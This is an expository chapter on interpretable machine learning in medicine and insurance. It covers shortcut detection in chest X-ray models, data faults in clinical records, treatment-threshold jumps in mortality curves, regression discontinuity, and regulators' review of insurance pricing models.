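These checks are still needed with larger models and more varied data. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which a network for detecting pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. However, the way MedCLIP's confidence grew from layer to layer still suggested that it relied on drains to some extent.

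The smaller gap is hard to interpret, because another network had supplied the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of these images and found drains in three labelled "no drain". Mistakes like these could hide part of a real gap. The public data sets they used also included a blank grey image and an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

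Developers can now edit an X-ray and see how a model's predictions change. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a chosen abnormality to a real image while leaving the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. They edited images with no abnormal findings and ran five existing and new models on them before and after the edit. In Ark+, the existing model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that patients with one abnormality tend to have others, so any sign of illness raises all the estimates.

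Some of that movement may be correct. According to two radiologists, the tool also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images when used to add most other conditions, and a model should respond to an enlarged heart. But Cooke and colleagues tested the diagnosis further by trying a repair. They trained a network on edited images as well as real ones, and it reacted less to unrelated abnormalities. On Spanish X-rays from outside its training data, its AUROC for hernia was 0.898, compared with 0.784 for a network trained only on real images from the same collection. AUROC rose only from 0.664 to 0.675 for pneumonia and fell slightly for lung masses. Because each edit added only one abnormality, the new network also tended to underestimate other conditions once it had detected one.

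Models that answer written questions about X-rays can also take the shortcut of ignoring the X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then asked the same questions with different images. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever the image. Four systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their previously correct answers when the researchers substituted an X-ray that made those answers wrong.

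A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the images. On 452 questions about conditions that were always present, it scored 91.8%, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. Accuracy on such a test cannot show that a system used the patient's X-ray. Swapping the X-ray for another and checking whether the answers change can show this.

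A model's written explanation does not establish that it used the X-ray either. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a small language model that was trained on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark and never given an image. It beat every image-reading model on the benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described visual reasoning, some of which were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

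Researchers do not always run these checks, even when they know about them. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a 2026 study of COVID-19 and viral pneumonia, tested its network on images from an independent hospital. The paper acknowledges that it did not cover up markers, borders or areas outside the lungs to see whether the network depended on them.

### A debugging procedure for tabular records

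Most clinical prediction models use tables, with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. An explanation of such a model lists the influential features, and the developer can then ask when and why staff recorded each entry and what a blank means. If the answers suggest a fault, the developer reruns or refits the model to check whether it is real. Four faults are worth checking for in any set of medical records.

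*Target leakage* occurs when a feature contains information about the outcome that won't be available at the time of prediction. The codes for cardiac arrest and brain death in Ramadan and colleagues' hospital models are examples. To measure how much leakage raised a model's performance, the developer can remove every entry made after the time of prediction and refit the model. If the AUROC drops from 0.97 to 0.80, say, the later entries accounted for the difference. A very high AUROC, or one feature with a much larger attribution than the rest, is a reason to run this test early. Checking only the top features is not enough, because some leaks have small attributions.

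*Missing values coded as zero* can look like measurements. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) returned to the pneumonia records, in which a heart rate of zero usually meant a normal one. In the additive model they fitted, a zero lowered the risk score by 0.04, while a heart rate between 38 and 125 raised it by 0.22. The records had no values in that range, so the model interpolated between the scores for dangerously slow and dangerously fast heart rates. If a hospital began to record normal heart rates instead of coding them as zero, the model's predicted odds of death for those patients would rise by a factor of about 1.3.

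Entering a heart rate of 80 for some patients with a normal pulse and rerunning the model would reveal this fault. A test on the old records would not, because they also list every normal heart rate as zero. The best repair is to recover the true measurements. If that is impossible, Chen and colleagues suggest redrawing the curve, as Caruana's team proposed for asthma, so that normal heart rates get the same score as zero.

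Labels are *reversed* when the file records deaths as survivals and survivals as deaths. The AUROC may still look excellent, because the same mistake affects the patients used for fitting and for testing. But nearly every factor in the explanation will have the wrong sign, with old age, low blood pressure and failing kidneys all lowering the estimated risk. A whole list of surprising signs is strong evidence of an error, although a single one is only weak evidence, as the age term in the kidney failure equation showed. To confirm the error, the developer can compare a few dozen rows with the patients' notes and count the outcomes at each hospital separately, in case only one has reversed its labels. If 80% of a hospital's patients apparently died, its labels are probably reversed.

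When doctors order a test only for patients who look sick, the decision to test is informative whatever the result. Suppose doctors measure lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, in 2,000 of 10,000 emergency patients because they look ill. Of the 1,200 whose result is normal, 10% die, compared with 2% of the 8,000 untested patients. A model trained on these data will correctly associate a missing result with lower risk. If the hospital then starts to test everyone, thousands of fairly healthy people will have normal results, and the model will estimate their risk at 10% instead of 2%.

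To detect this, developers can give missing results their own code and look at its score. In an additive model whose scores average zero, the score for "missing" should be close to zero if results are missing by chance. Chen and colleagues divide the score by its standard error to judge whether it is further from zero than chance would explain. In simulations where 20% or 30% of the values were missing, this test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of the data sets with values missing by chance. It detected about 89% of the cases in which other features determined what was missing. A standard test detected all of these cases but gave more false alarms.

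Another check is to fit a model to the suspicious information alone. For lactate, this would be whether a patient had the test, without the result. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* tests whether heart attacks can be predicted from the recording machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. Zech and colleagues' rule that ranked patients by hospital served the same purpose. If such a model predicts well, the shortcut is available, and the developer has to find out whether the main model uses it.

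### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Zech's and DeGrave's teams both had reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at heatmaps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone with no such suspicion. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one category. For example, they put the letters "MGH" on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

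The researchers confirmed that each network used its planted signal by adding that signal to images from other categories. They classed a network as defective if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the category linked to the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal tested. This test directly shows whether a network relies on a signal, but only someone who already knows which signal to add can run it.

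When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps of defective networks highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the tag's location, four heatmap methods scored from 0.65 to 0.81 for hand X-rays. But the heatmaps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also scored from 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on it, but doesn't show that it does. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it, because a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, and blur has no obvious location.

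A heatmap cannot highlight the tag in images that lack it, and developers who do not suspect the tag have no reason to choose images that contain it. The maps of defective and normal networks did differ somewhat on such images, but a developer usually has no normal copy for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. However, it also relies on comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut. This comparison can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but not that a person would notice it.

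Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed networks from 1, definitely not fit for use, to 5, definitely fit. Participants who had no warning about shortcuts gave the defective networks a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the networks. Even among participants told what to look for, only TCAV, a method that measures how much a named concept such as stripes affects the output, lowered the median to 2. The participants were not doctors, and about half had never fitted a model, so the results apply more to ordinary users than to a specialist team.

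Developers should therefore not rely on explanations to identify which signals to suspect. They can look through the images by hand, as Zech and colleagues did, ask the technicians how the images were made, and test the model at hospitals with different equipment. Janizek also pointed out that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problem becomes clear only after someone has looked at many.

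### What a clinician can find at the bedside

Clinicians normally see a model's explanation for one patient at a time. In a randomised survey published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether that is enough to detect a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

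Each participant first diagnosed two patients without a model. They then diagnosed six patients with a model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see heatmaps as well. Without any model, the participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
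|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard model did good, and heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss. Chance could easily have produced that recovery, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit, but not with heatmaps reliably protecting clinicians from a biased model. Heatmaps also appeared to add 1.5 points with the standard model, but that gain is too small and uncertain to matter much.

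University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the models shown to participants. It gave a high estimate of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age. To spot the fault, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, realise that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and conclude that the estimate was worthless for the patient. The estimate itself would not have looked strange, because pneumonia is a reasonable suspicion in an 84-year-old who is struggling to breathe.

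A developer with test data could have found the same fault without a heatmap. Among patients known not to have pneumonia, the model would have given much higher estimates for those over 80 than for those slightly younger. The developer could also have refitted the model to data in which pneumonia was equally common at all ages and checked whether the jump disappeared. A clinician at the bedside has no such comparison group, usually cannot change the image and rerun the model, and may not learn the correct diagnosis until much later. Jabbour's participants each saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

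Clinicians know things about the patient that the test data may lack. A doctor who can see that a patient already has a chest drain knows to discount the model's alarm about a collapsed lung. If the doctor reports the case, the developers can compare the model's performance on images with and without drains.

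## Jumps in death risk at round numbers

Rerunning a model can confirm a suspected fault in it, but not a discovery about patients or their care. In the additive pneumonia model, for example, the curve for age has two small jumps that Caruana and colleagues noticed but could not explain.

The age score is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, then rises quickly to +0.35 at 86. On this curve alone, an 86-year-old has nearly twice the odds of death of a 40-year-old. The score jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be linked to retirement at about 65, after which people may have become less active, changed insurer or waited longer to see a doctor. They wonder whether the second occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it. Either jump could also be due to chance or to other features. The error bars are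 fairly tight around 67 and wider from 86 onwards, so the jump at 86 is less certain.

Decision trees can only produce steps, and some steps will be larger than others by chance. Smooth curves avoid this but can hide a real jump. Caruana warns in his slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. This is a reasonable presumption, because whether a number is round depends on the unit, which has no effect on the body. For example, a creatinine level of 3 milligrams per decilitre is 265 in micromoles per litre, the unit European laboratories use.

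### How a treatment threshold makes a step

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level usually means the kidneys are failing. Suppose a hospital starts a kidney treatment when creatinine reaches 3.0 mg/dL. In this invented example, the risk of death without treatment rises steadily with creatinine. With treatment, the risk is 22% at every level, because the treatment prevents the harm from failing kidneys but has dangers of its own.

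| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 2.4 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2.9 | 24.5% | 22% | 24.5% |
| 3.0 | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| 5.0 | 35% | 22% | 22% |

The recorded risk climbs to almost 25% and then drops to 22% at the threshold. Patients at 2.9 die more often than patients at 5.0, whose kidneys are much worse. Write *t*(*x*) for the share of patients treated at level *x*, and *r*₀(*x*) and *r*₁(*x*) for the risks without and with treatment:

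recorded risk = [1 − *t*(*x*)] × *r*₀(*x*) + *t*(*x*) × *r*₁(*x*)

Neither *r*₀ nor *r*₁ has a break at 3.0, so the break in the recorded risk comes from *t*, which describes what doctors do. The drop equals the increase in the share of patients treated multiplied by the benefit of treatment at that level. A drop of three percentage points could mean that every patient starts a treatment that saves three lives per 100 treated, or that a third of them start one that saves nine per 100 treated.

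The direction of the step also indicates whether the treatment threshold is too high or too low. The best threshold in the example is 2.4, where the risk is the same with or without treatment, so a hospital that used it would have no step in its records. A hospital that started treatment at 2.0 would have an upward step, because patients at that level would do slightly better without treatment. If doctors follow a threshold only loosely, the step becomes a hump, with the highest risk at some middle level.

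### The search for steps and humps

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Death by Round Numbers*, tried to find such shapes automatically and use them to identify treatments that hospitals could give differently. They published a journal version, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, in 2025. They used the pneumonia records and three versions (24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays) of MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

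They fitted an additive model of death to each data set, using 100 resamples of the patients to estimate the uncertainty of every curve. To test a step, they replaced it with a straight slope between the neighbouring points and compared how well the two curves fitted the outcomes:

*T* = log P(outcomes | curve with the step) − log P(outcomes | curve with the slope)

A large positive *T* favours the step. If researchers calculate *T* on the same patients they used to fit the curve, it will be biased towards the step, so they also need to check whether the step recurs in the resamples. To find humps, Lengerich and colleagues looked for places where a curve turns from rising to falling. They ignored valleys because most blood tests have a healthy range in the middle, with higher risk on either side.

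Among the pneumonia patients, risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) was below 80. In the intensive care data, risk jumped at ages 50, 55, 60 and 80. The first three jumps faded in the more recent records, but the one at 80 appears in all three versions of the data. Lengerich and colleagues do not list jumps at 67 or 86, the ages where the pneumonia model has them. Intensive care patients have many different illnesses, so the pneumonia jumps could still be real, but the intensive care data do not support them.

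The risk of death rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, as doctors would expect, but it fell beyond 150. After adjustment for the other features, patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium, which might explain their lower risk.

The risk curve for creatinine had a similar hump. In the newest version of MIMIC, adjusted risk was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and lower for those with severely raised creatinine. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow, round-the-clock form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis and close monitoring protect the patients with the worst kidney function, and that more patients with lower creatinine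 could benefit from the same care.

### The estimate of 8,000 deaths

In 2022, Lengerich and colleagues estimated that the creatinine pattern corresponds to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. An estimate of this kind has the form

excess deaths = Σ (patients at level *x*) × (recorded risk at *x* − achievable risk at *x*)

Hospitals can count patients and deaths, but nobody has observed the achievable risk. Inferring it from patients with higher creatinine requires assuming that treatment explains their lower risk and would work as well, with no more complications, in patients with less kidney damage. The national figure also depends on one hospital in Boston being representative of the whole country.

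In the invented hospital, the estimate of lives saved depends heavily on the second assumption. Suppose treatment is more dangerous for patients with less kidney damage, so that the risk of death with treatment rises from 22% at a creatinine of 3.0 to 25% at 2.5. The records would look the same, because nobody below 3.0 gets the treatment. But treating earlier would help only patients above about 2.7, and if patients are spread evenly over these levels, it would save fewer than half as many lives.

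The abstract of the 2025 version omits the figure of 8,000. The article says that prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned starting point, are needed to establish a causal link.

### What a fitted model can teach about the world

A more modest claim about the world is that intensive care patients with moderately raised creatinine really did die more often than similar patients with severely raised creatinine. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2024) make a strong case in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanations can support such claims.

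They concede that the individual weights in a complex model usually don't correspond to anything in the world. But a well-fitted model as a whole approximates the true proportion of patients with given features who die, so researchers can learn about that proportion by analyzing the model. Researchers should first define what they want to know as a quantity they could calculate from the true proportions. Then they can estimate it from the fitted model and the data, and report how uncertain the estimate is.

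Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) work this out for two common explanations in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction when a feature is set to the same value for every patient. Permutation feature importance is the increase in a model's error when someone shuffles one column of the data. For the plot, the quantity of interest is

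PD(*x*) = E[ *f\**(*x*, *X*₋ⱼ) ]

where *f\** is the true proportion who die and *X*₋ⱼ stands for patients' other features. Researchers estimate it by using the fitted model in place of *f\** and averaging over the patients in their data. The result may be off because the model is systematically wrong, because it has picked up accidents of the sample, or because the average covers a limited number of patients.

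If researchers draw the plot from a single fitted model, they can estimate only the last of these errors. Molnar and colleagues therefore refit the model on resampled data and average the curves. They also widen the confidence interval, because the resamples share many patients and so resemble each other more than new samples would. The wider interval still does not cover systematic error, such as when a method smooths away a sharp jump in every refit.

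This kind of inference requires patients who represent the population of interest and a model that predicts about as well as possible. Researchers must also avoid combinations of features that hardly occur. Setting everyone's creatinine to 8, for example, creates such combinations because it includes people whose other kidney tests are normal. When these conditions hold, researchers learn about an association, with a margin of error, in the process that generated the data. That process includes the habits of doctors and record-keepers as well as the disease.

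### Refits, other hospitals and other units

Even an association may be due to chance. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, regard validation as the main challenge for discoveries made with such models. A developer can check a prediction against what happened to the patient, but the records don't show which features are truly important. Allen and colleagues review two practical approaches. Researchers can look for patterns in one part of the data and test them in another, or they can vary the data, repeat the analysis and keep the patterns that recur.

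*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* also recommends repeating the analysis with several kinds of model, since equally accurate models can rank features differently. It proposes judging an exploratory finding by whether it fits existing biological knowledge. That criterion would count against the creatinine hump, which attracted attention because it contradicts what doctors expect.

Stability across refits protects only against chance. If asthma patients died less often because they received better care, their low death rate would appear in almost every resample of the same records. Testing the model on patients from other hospitals and other years is a harder test, which Caruana also recommends. Comparing the three versions of MIMIC is a weak form of this test, because they all come from one hospital and the second contains most of the patients in the first.

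Results from elsewhere support only part of the creatinine pattern. *Trajectory models of serum creatinine and 28-day mortality in critically ill patients* (2026) describes patients who had both sepsis and type 2 diabetes. Their risk of death rose as average creatinine over the first three days went from 1.5 to 3.0. Above 3.0, the risk levelled off, with wide uncertainty, instead of falling. A smooth curve like this study's might miss a narrow peak, but it should detect a large and lasting fall given enough patients.

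An association can also hold in several places without being a guide to treatment. Wang (2025) links a critical range of blood chloride on admission to the prognosis of intensive care patients in both China and the United States. In one hospital in Sichuan, the rate of death for patients in that range was 2.20 times as high. This agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that correcting a patient's chloride would help.

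If a step in risk comes from medical practice, it should move when the treatment rule changes. A hospital that measures creatinine in micromoles per litre might start treatment at 300, which is 3.4 mg/dL. If risk there peaked at a different level than in Boston, in line with the local rule, that would be good evidence for the treatment explanation. If the peak were at the same level everywhere, a biological explanation would be more likely.

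Researchers would have to name the threshold before looking at the curve. In their 2022 work, Lengerich and colleagues point to bends at 3 and 5 mg/dL among pneumonia patients. The intensive care data have treatment jumps at 3 and 6, and two widely used severity scores have a cutoff at 3.5. With this many candidate thresholds, almost any bend between 3 and 6 would be close to one.

### Other reasons for the creatinine hump

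Patients with moderate creatinine may die more often for reasons unrelated to who gets dialysis. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* compares people who received dialysis for a sudden loss of kidney function. Among those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL before dialysis, 44.9% died within 30 days, compared with 21.9% of those at 4 or above. After adjustment for other features, the odds of death were still 1.77 times as high in the lower-creatinine group. Unequal access to dialysis cannot explain this difference, since everyone in the study received it.

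One possible reason is that muscle produces creatinine, so a frail patient with little muscle can have failing kidneys and only a moderately high reading. *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality*, an analysis of patients from a dialysis trial, includes proxies for muscle mass but describes them as inadequate. Extra fluid also dilutes creatinine, and very sick patients often receive a lot of fluid. Doctors may also start dialysis at a lower creatinine in patients who are deteriorating for other reasons.

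The group with very high creatinine may be unusual as well. It probably includes people on long-term dialysis, for whom such readings are normal and who may be in intensive care for a reason other than kidney failure. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that intensive care patients on long-term dialysis had shorter stays and lower mortality than patients with the most advanced stage of kidney disease who were not yet on dialysis. Dialysis may have protected them, but they had also already lived with kidney failure long enough to be in a dialysis programme.

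The additive model could produce the same hump under any of these explanations. Adding muscle mass and long-term dialysis as features would help distinguish between the explanations, if the hospital recorded both well.

### Comparing patients on either side of a cutoff

Researchers can also use a treatment threshold to test whether the treatment works. In 1960, the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced regression discontinuity, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it. Patients with creatinine levels of 2.9 and 3.0 are very similar, and the difference between those levels is small enough to come from error in the blood test. If doctors treat patients much more often at 3.0, and deaths suddenly fall there, the treatment is the likely cause.

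Suppose that a group of hospitals advises doctors to consider dialysis from 3.0 mg/dL, and that doctors follow the advice only some of the time:

| Invented data | Creatinine 2.8–2.9 | Creatinine 3.0–3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Received dialysis | 400 (20%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Died | 600 (30%) | 520 (26%) |

The death rate is four points lower above the cutoff, although these patients have slightly worse kidneys. If risk otherwise rises by five points for each mg/dL, the average difference of 0.2 between the groups should have added one point. The drop at the cutoff is therefore about five points. The cutoff changed treatment for only 40% of patients, so the estimated effect of dialysis is

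(jump in risk) / (jump in share treated) = −5 points / 0.40 = −12.5 points

This means 12.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients whose treatment depended on their side of the cutoff. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 20 fewer deaths. With only 200 patients in each group, it would run from about 34 fewer deaths to 9 more, so the method needs many patients close to the cutoff.

Comparing patients on either side of the cutoff also assumes that, without the rule, risk would change smoothly at a creatinine of 3.0. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether age, blood pressure and other features recorded before treatment jump at the cutoff. Doctors must also be unable to choose which side a patient falls on. A doctor worried about someone at 2.9 might repeat the test until it reads 3.0, which would leave suspiciously few patients just below the cutoff and too many just above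 it. Researchers must also use a reading from before treatment, because dialysis removes creatinine from the blood.

Dividing by the jump in treatment requires two more assumptions. Reaching 3.0 must not make any doctor less likely to use dialysis, and it must affect deaths only through dialysis. If the same reading also prompts a visit from a kidney specialist, the five-point drop is the combined effect of the visit and the dialysis. Even if every assumption holds, the result applies only to patients near 3.0 and not to someone at 2.0, so it could support only part of an estimate like the 8,000 deaths.

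Lengerich and colleagues compare the shapes of the risk and treatment curves, which is a less demanding check than a regression discontinuity analysis. They used their model to form the hypothesis and decide where to test it. A regression discontinuity analysis could use the sharp increases in dialysis at 3 and 6 if risk also changes abruptly at those levels. A broad hump in risk would not be enough, because frailty or long-term dialysis could produce one without any jump at the cutoff.

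The method can also test the insurance explanation for the pneumonia model's jump at 67. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare, which is public health insurance, at 65. *Does Medicare Save Lives?* (Card, Dobkin and Maestas, 2009) compared patients just under and just over that age, using more than 400,000 emergency admissions for conditions that could not wait. The number of admissions did not jump at 65, which suggests that the two groups were equally ill. The share of patients who died within seven days fell at 65 by almost one percentage point, or about a fifth. Gaining Medicare therefore seems unlikely to explain the rise in risk at 67, although pneumonia patients in the late 1980s may have differed from these patients.

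### What trials have found about earlier kidney care

Randomised trials test more directly whether earlier dialysis benefits patients. *Timing of initiation of renal replacement therapy in acute kidney injury* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) combined 18 such trials, with 2,856 patients. The risk of death with early dialysis was 0.98 times the risk with delayed dialysis (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.08).

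These trials compared earlier with later treatment, not one creatinine cutoff with another. They also address timing only for patients who can safely wait, not for those with urgent problems such as fluid in the lungs or dangerously high potassium (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Timing of renal replacement therapy initiation for acute kidney injury*). The results do not support the idea that starting dialysis sooner saves lives, but they do not exclude a modest benefit. In the first invented hospital, treating patients at 2.9 would reduce their risk from 24.5% to 22%, a relative fall of about 10%, which is just inside the confidence interval.

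Lengerich and colleagues also credit closer monitoring, so earlier attention from specialists might help even if earlier dialysis does not. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes a University of Chicago trial of a related idea. When a machine-learning score indicated that a hospital patient was at risk of severe kidney injury, a kidney specialist examined the patient and reviewed fluids, drug doses and electrolytes. Among 180 randomised patients, these visits did not prevent rises in peak creatinine.

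The trial began with a prediction of who was at risk, not with an explanation of a model, and its patients did not yet have kidney injury. It was also too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. To test the hypothesis from the creatinine curve, researchers would have to randomise intensive care patients with creatinine levels between 3 and 5 to either usual care or the care that hospitals now give patients with higher levels, and compare how many die.

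## A car insurance pricing model before a regulator

A car insurer doesn't need a randomised trial to charge a 20-year-old more than a 50-year-old. It needs to predict what its customers will cost, and a lasting correlation is enough for that, as it is for an insurer forecasting pneumonia deaths. But American car insurers must also give state officials reasons for their prices, and people can easily mistake those reasons for causes of accidents.

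### How an insurer builds and files a premium

An insurer starts from the *loss cost*, the average amount it expects to pay in claims for a customer over a year. If one customer in twenty makes a claim and the average claim is $8,000, the loss cost is $400. The premium also has to cover expenses and profit. A rating plan usually sets it by multiplying a base rate by one factor for each rating variable, which is the insurance term for a feature. With invented factors for a 20-year-old in a city who has an older car and good credit, the premium is

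$500 × 1.6 (age) × 0.9 (car) × 1.2 (city) × 0.85 (credit) = $734

The factors generally come from a generalized linear model, or GLM, which adds up terms on a logarithmic scale:

log(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

In *Random Forest Models*, a presentation to insurance regulators, Kloese (2021) calls generalized linear models (GLMs) the industry standard. In a GLM with a log link, a coefficient of 0.47 for drivers under 25 becomes a factor of e^0.47, or about 1.6.

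A *rate filing* is the package of prices, rules and supporting evidence that an insurer sends to a state's insurance department. Some states must approve the rates before the insurer can use them, while others let the insurer use them first and review the filing later. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, issues guidance that has no legal force of its own. Its *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) notes that state laws typically forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". A price difference is unfair in this sense if it doesn't reflect a difference in expected cost.

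Regulators ask insurers to explain their pricing models because they must decide whether the rates are lawful. The insurer's managers and underwriters want to know whether they can safely sell policies at the model's prices. Customers want to know why they pay more than a colleague with a similar car, and how they could lower their premium. Because the premium depends on the model's output, an accurate explanation of the model can show them how to pay less, even if nothing in it would make them safer drivers.

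### Three questions for a neural network

Kuo and Lupton (2020), in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, propose that actuaries, regulators and representatives of the public agree on the questions an explanation must answer and on what counts as a good answer. A pricing model would then be interpretable if its explanations answered those questions. They try out three:

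- Which features contribute most to the model's accuracy?
- How does the predicted loss cost change, on average, as one input changes?
- How much does each characteristic contribute to the prediction for a particular policyholder?

Kuo and Lupton's data come from Brazil's insurance supervisor, which collects records on every insured car in the country. They used 1,707,651 records from the first half of 2012 and six features: the driver's age range and sex, the region, and the car's make, category and age. A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units predicted the loss cost for all types of claim combined. They did not tune or validate the network as an insurer would, so their results illustrate the explanations but are not evidence that the network sets good prices.

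They answered the first question with permutation feature importance. The make of the car mattered most and the driver's sex least. They caution that when features are correlated, each can look less important than it would alone.

For the second question, they drew a partial dependence plot for the age of the car. The average predicted cost fell until the car was about 18 years old and then rose. A histogram beside the plot showed that the rise was based on very few cars. The plot doesn't explain the fall, which could have several causes. For example, an old car costs less to replace after a theft, and its owner may drive it less. Keeping a car for another year would lower its predicted cost without making its driver any safer.

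The example for the third question was a man aged 18 to 25 with a seven-year-old, domestically built General Motors car. His predicted cost was slightly below average, because the car lowered it by more than his age and sex raised it. Sex was the least important feature overall, yet it visibly raised this man's estimate. A regulator who saw only the importance ranking could have missed that. Insurers in the European Union have been barred from varying premiums by sex since December 2012.

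Kuo and Lupton's breakdown of one person's prediction introduces the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. Suppose the average prediction is $500, and it becomes $700 for young drivers, $550 for men and $900 for young men. For a young man, sex adds $200 if age comes first (from $700 to $900) but only $50 if sex comes first (from $500 to $550). Shapley values average the two orders and give sex $125. An insurer could file any of these three figures as the contribution of sex, so a regulator needs to know the method as well as the number. None of the figures shows a customer how to pay less. That takes a different type of explanation, as Kuo and Lupton acknowledge, such as rerunning the model with one entry changed.

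### What regulators ask for now

When Kuo and Lupton wrote, the NAIC's guidance dealt mainly with GLMs, and many states struggled to review even those. In a 2017 NAIC survey they cite, regulators most often named complex filings or a shortage of staff and expertise as a key obstacle. Kloese reported that by late 2021 some insurers were filing additive models, collections of decision trees, and neural networks that mostly scored images. The NAIC adopted guidance on tree models in 2022 and on additive models in 2023.

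NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) ranks each piece of information from level 1, which a reviewer needs at the start, to level 4, which a reviewer requests only after serious concerns arise. Two of Kuo and Lupton's questions are now at level 1, where insurers should supply variable importance plots and, for every variable, at least one plot of how it relates to the predicted cost. The individual breakdown has no direct counterpart. The nearest items, both at level 2, are five to ten sample records from which a reviewer can reproduce the model's output, and enough information to explain premium changes to individual customers.

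States can ask NAIC staff for a technical review. In a draft manual, the NAIC (2025) proposes limiting these reviews mainly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in ten or more states. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they do not test whether its variables correlate with unlawful characteristics; they leave both to the states.

In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to an NAIC group, Sheh (2026) told regulators that attributions explain the model, not reality. Sheh also warned that SHAP may query a model about unrealistic combinations of inputs, such as a one-year-old who is six feet tall.

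Newer American rules concern how insurers manage their models as much as how they explain them. The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, which many states have adopted, asks insurers for a written programme to govern their use of AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that regulators are adding AI governance to their examinations of insurers, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports a wider trial of a common method for evaluating insurers' AI. Connecticut has proposed ongoing tests of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Colorado passed a law in 2021 to stop insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data and algorithms, and in 2025 it extended its governance rules from life insurers to car and health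 insurers.

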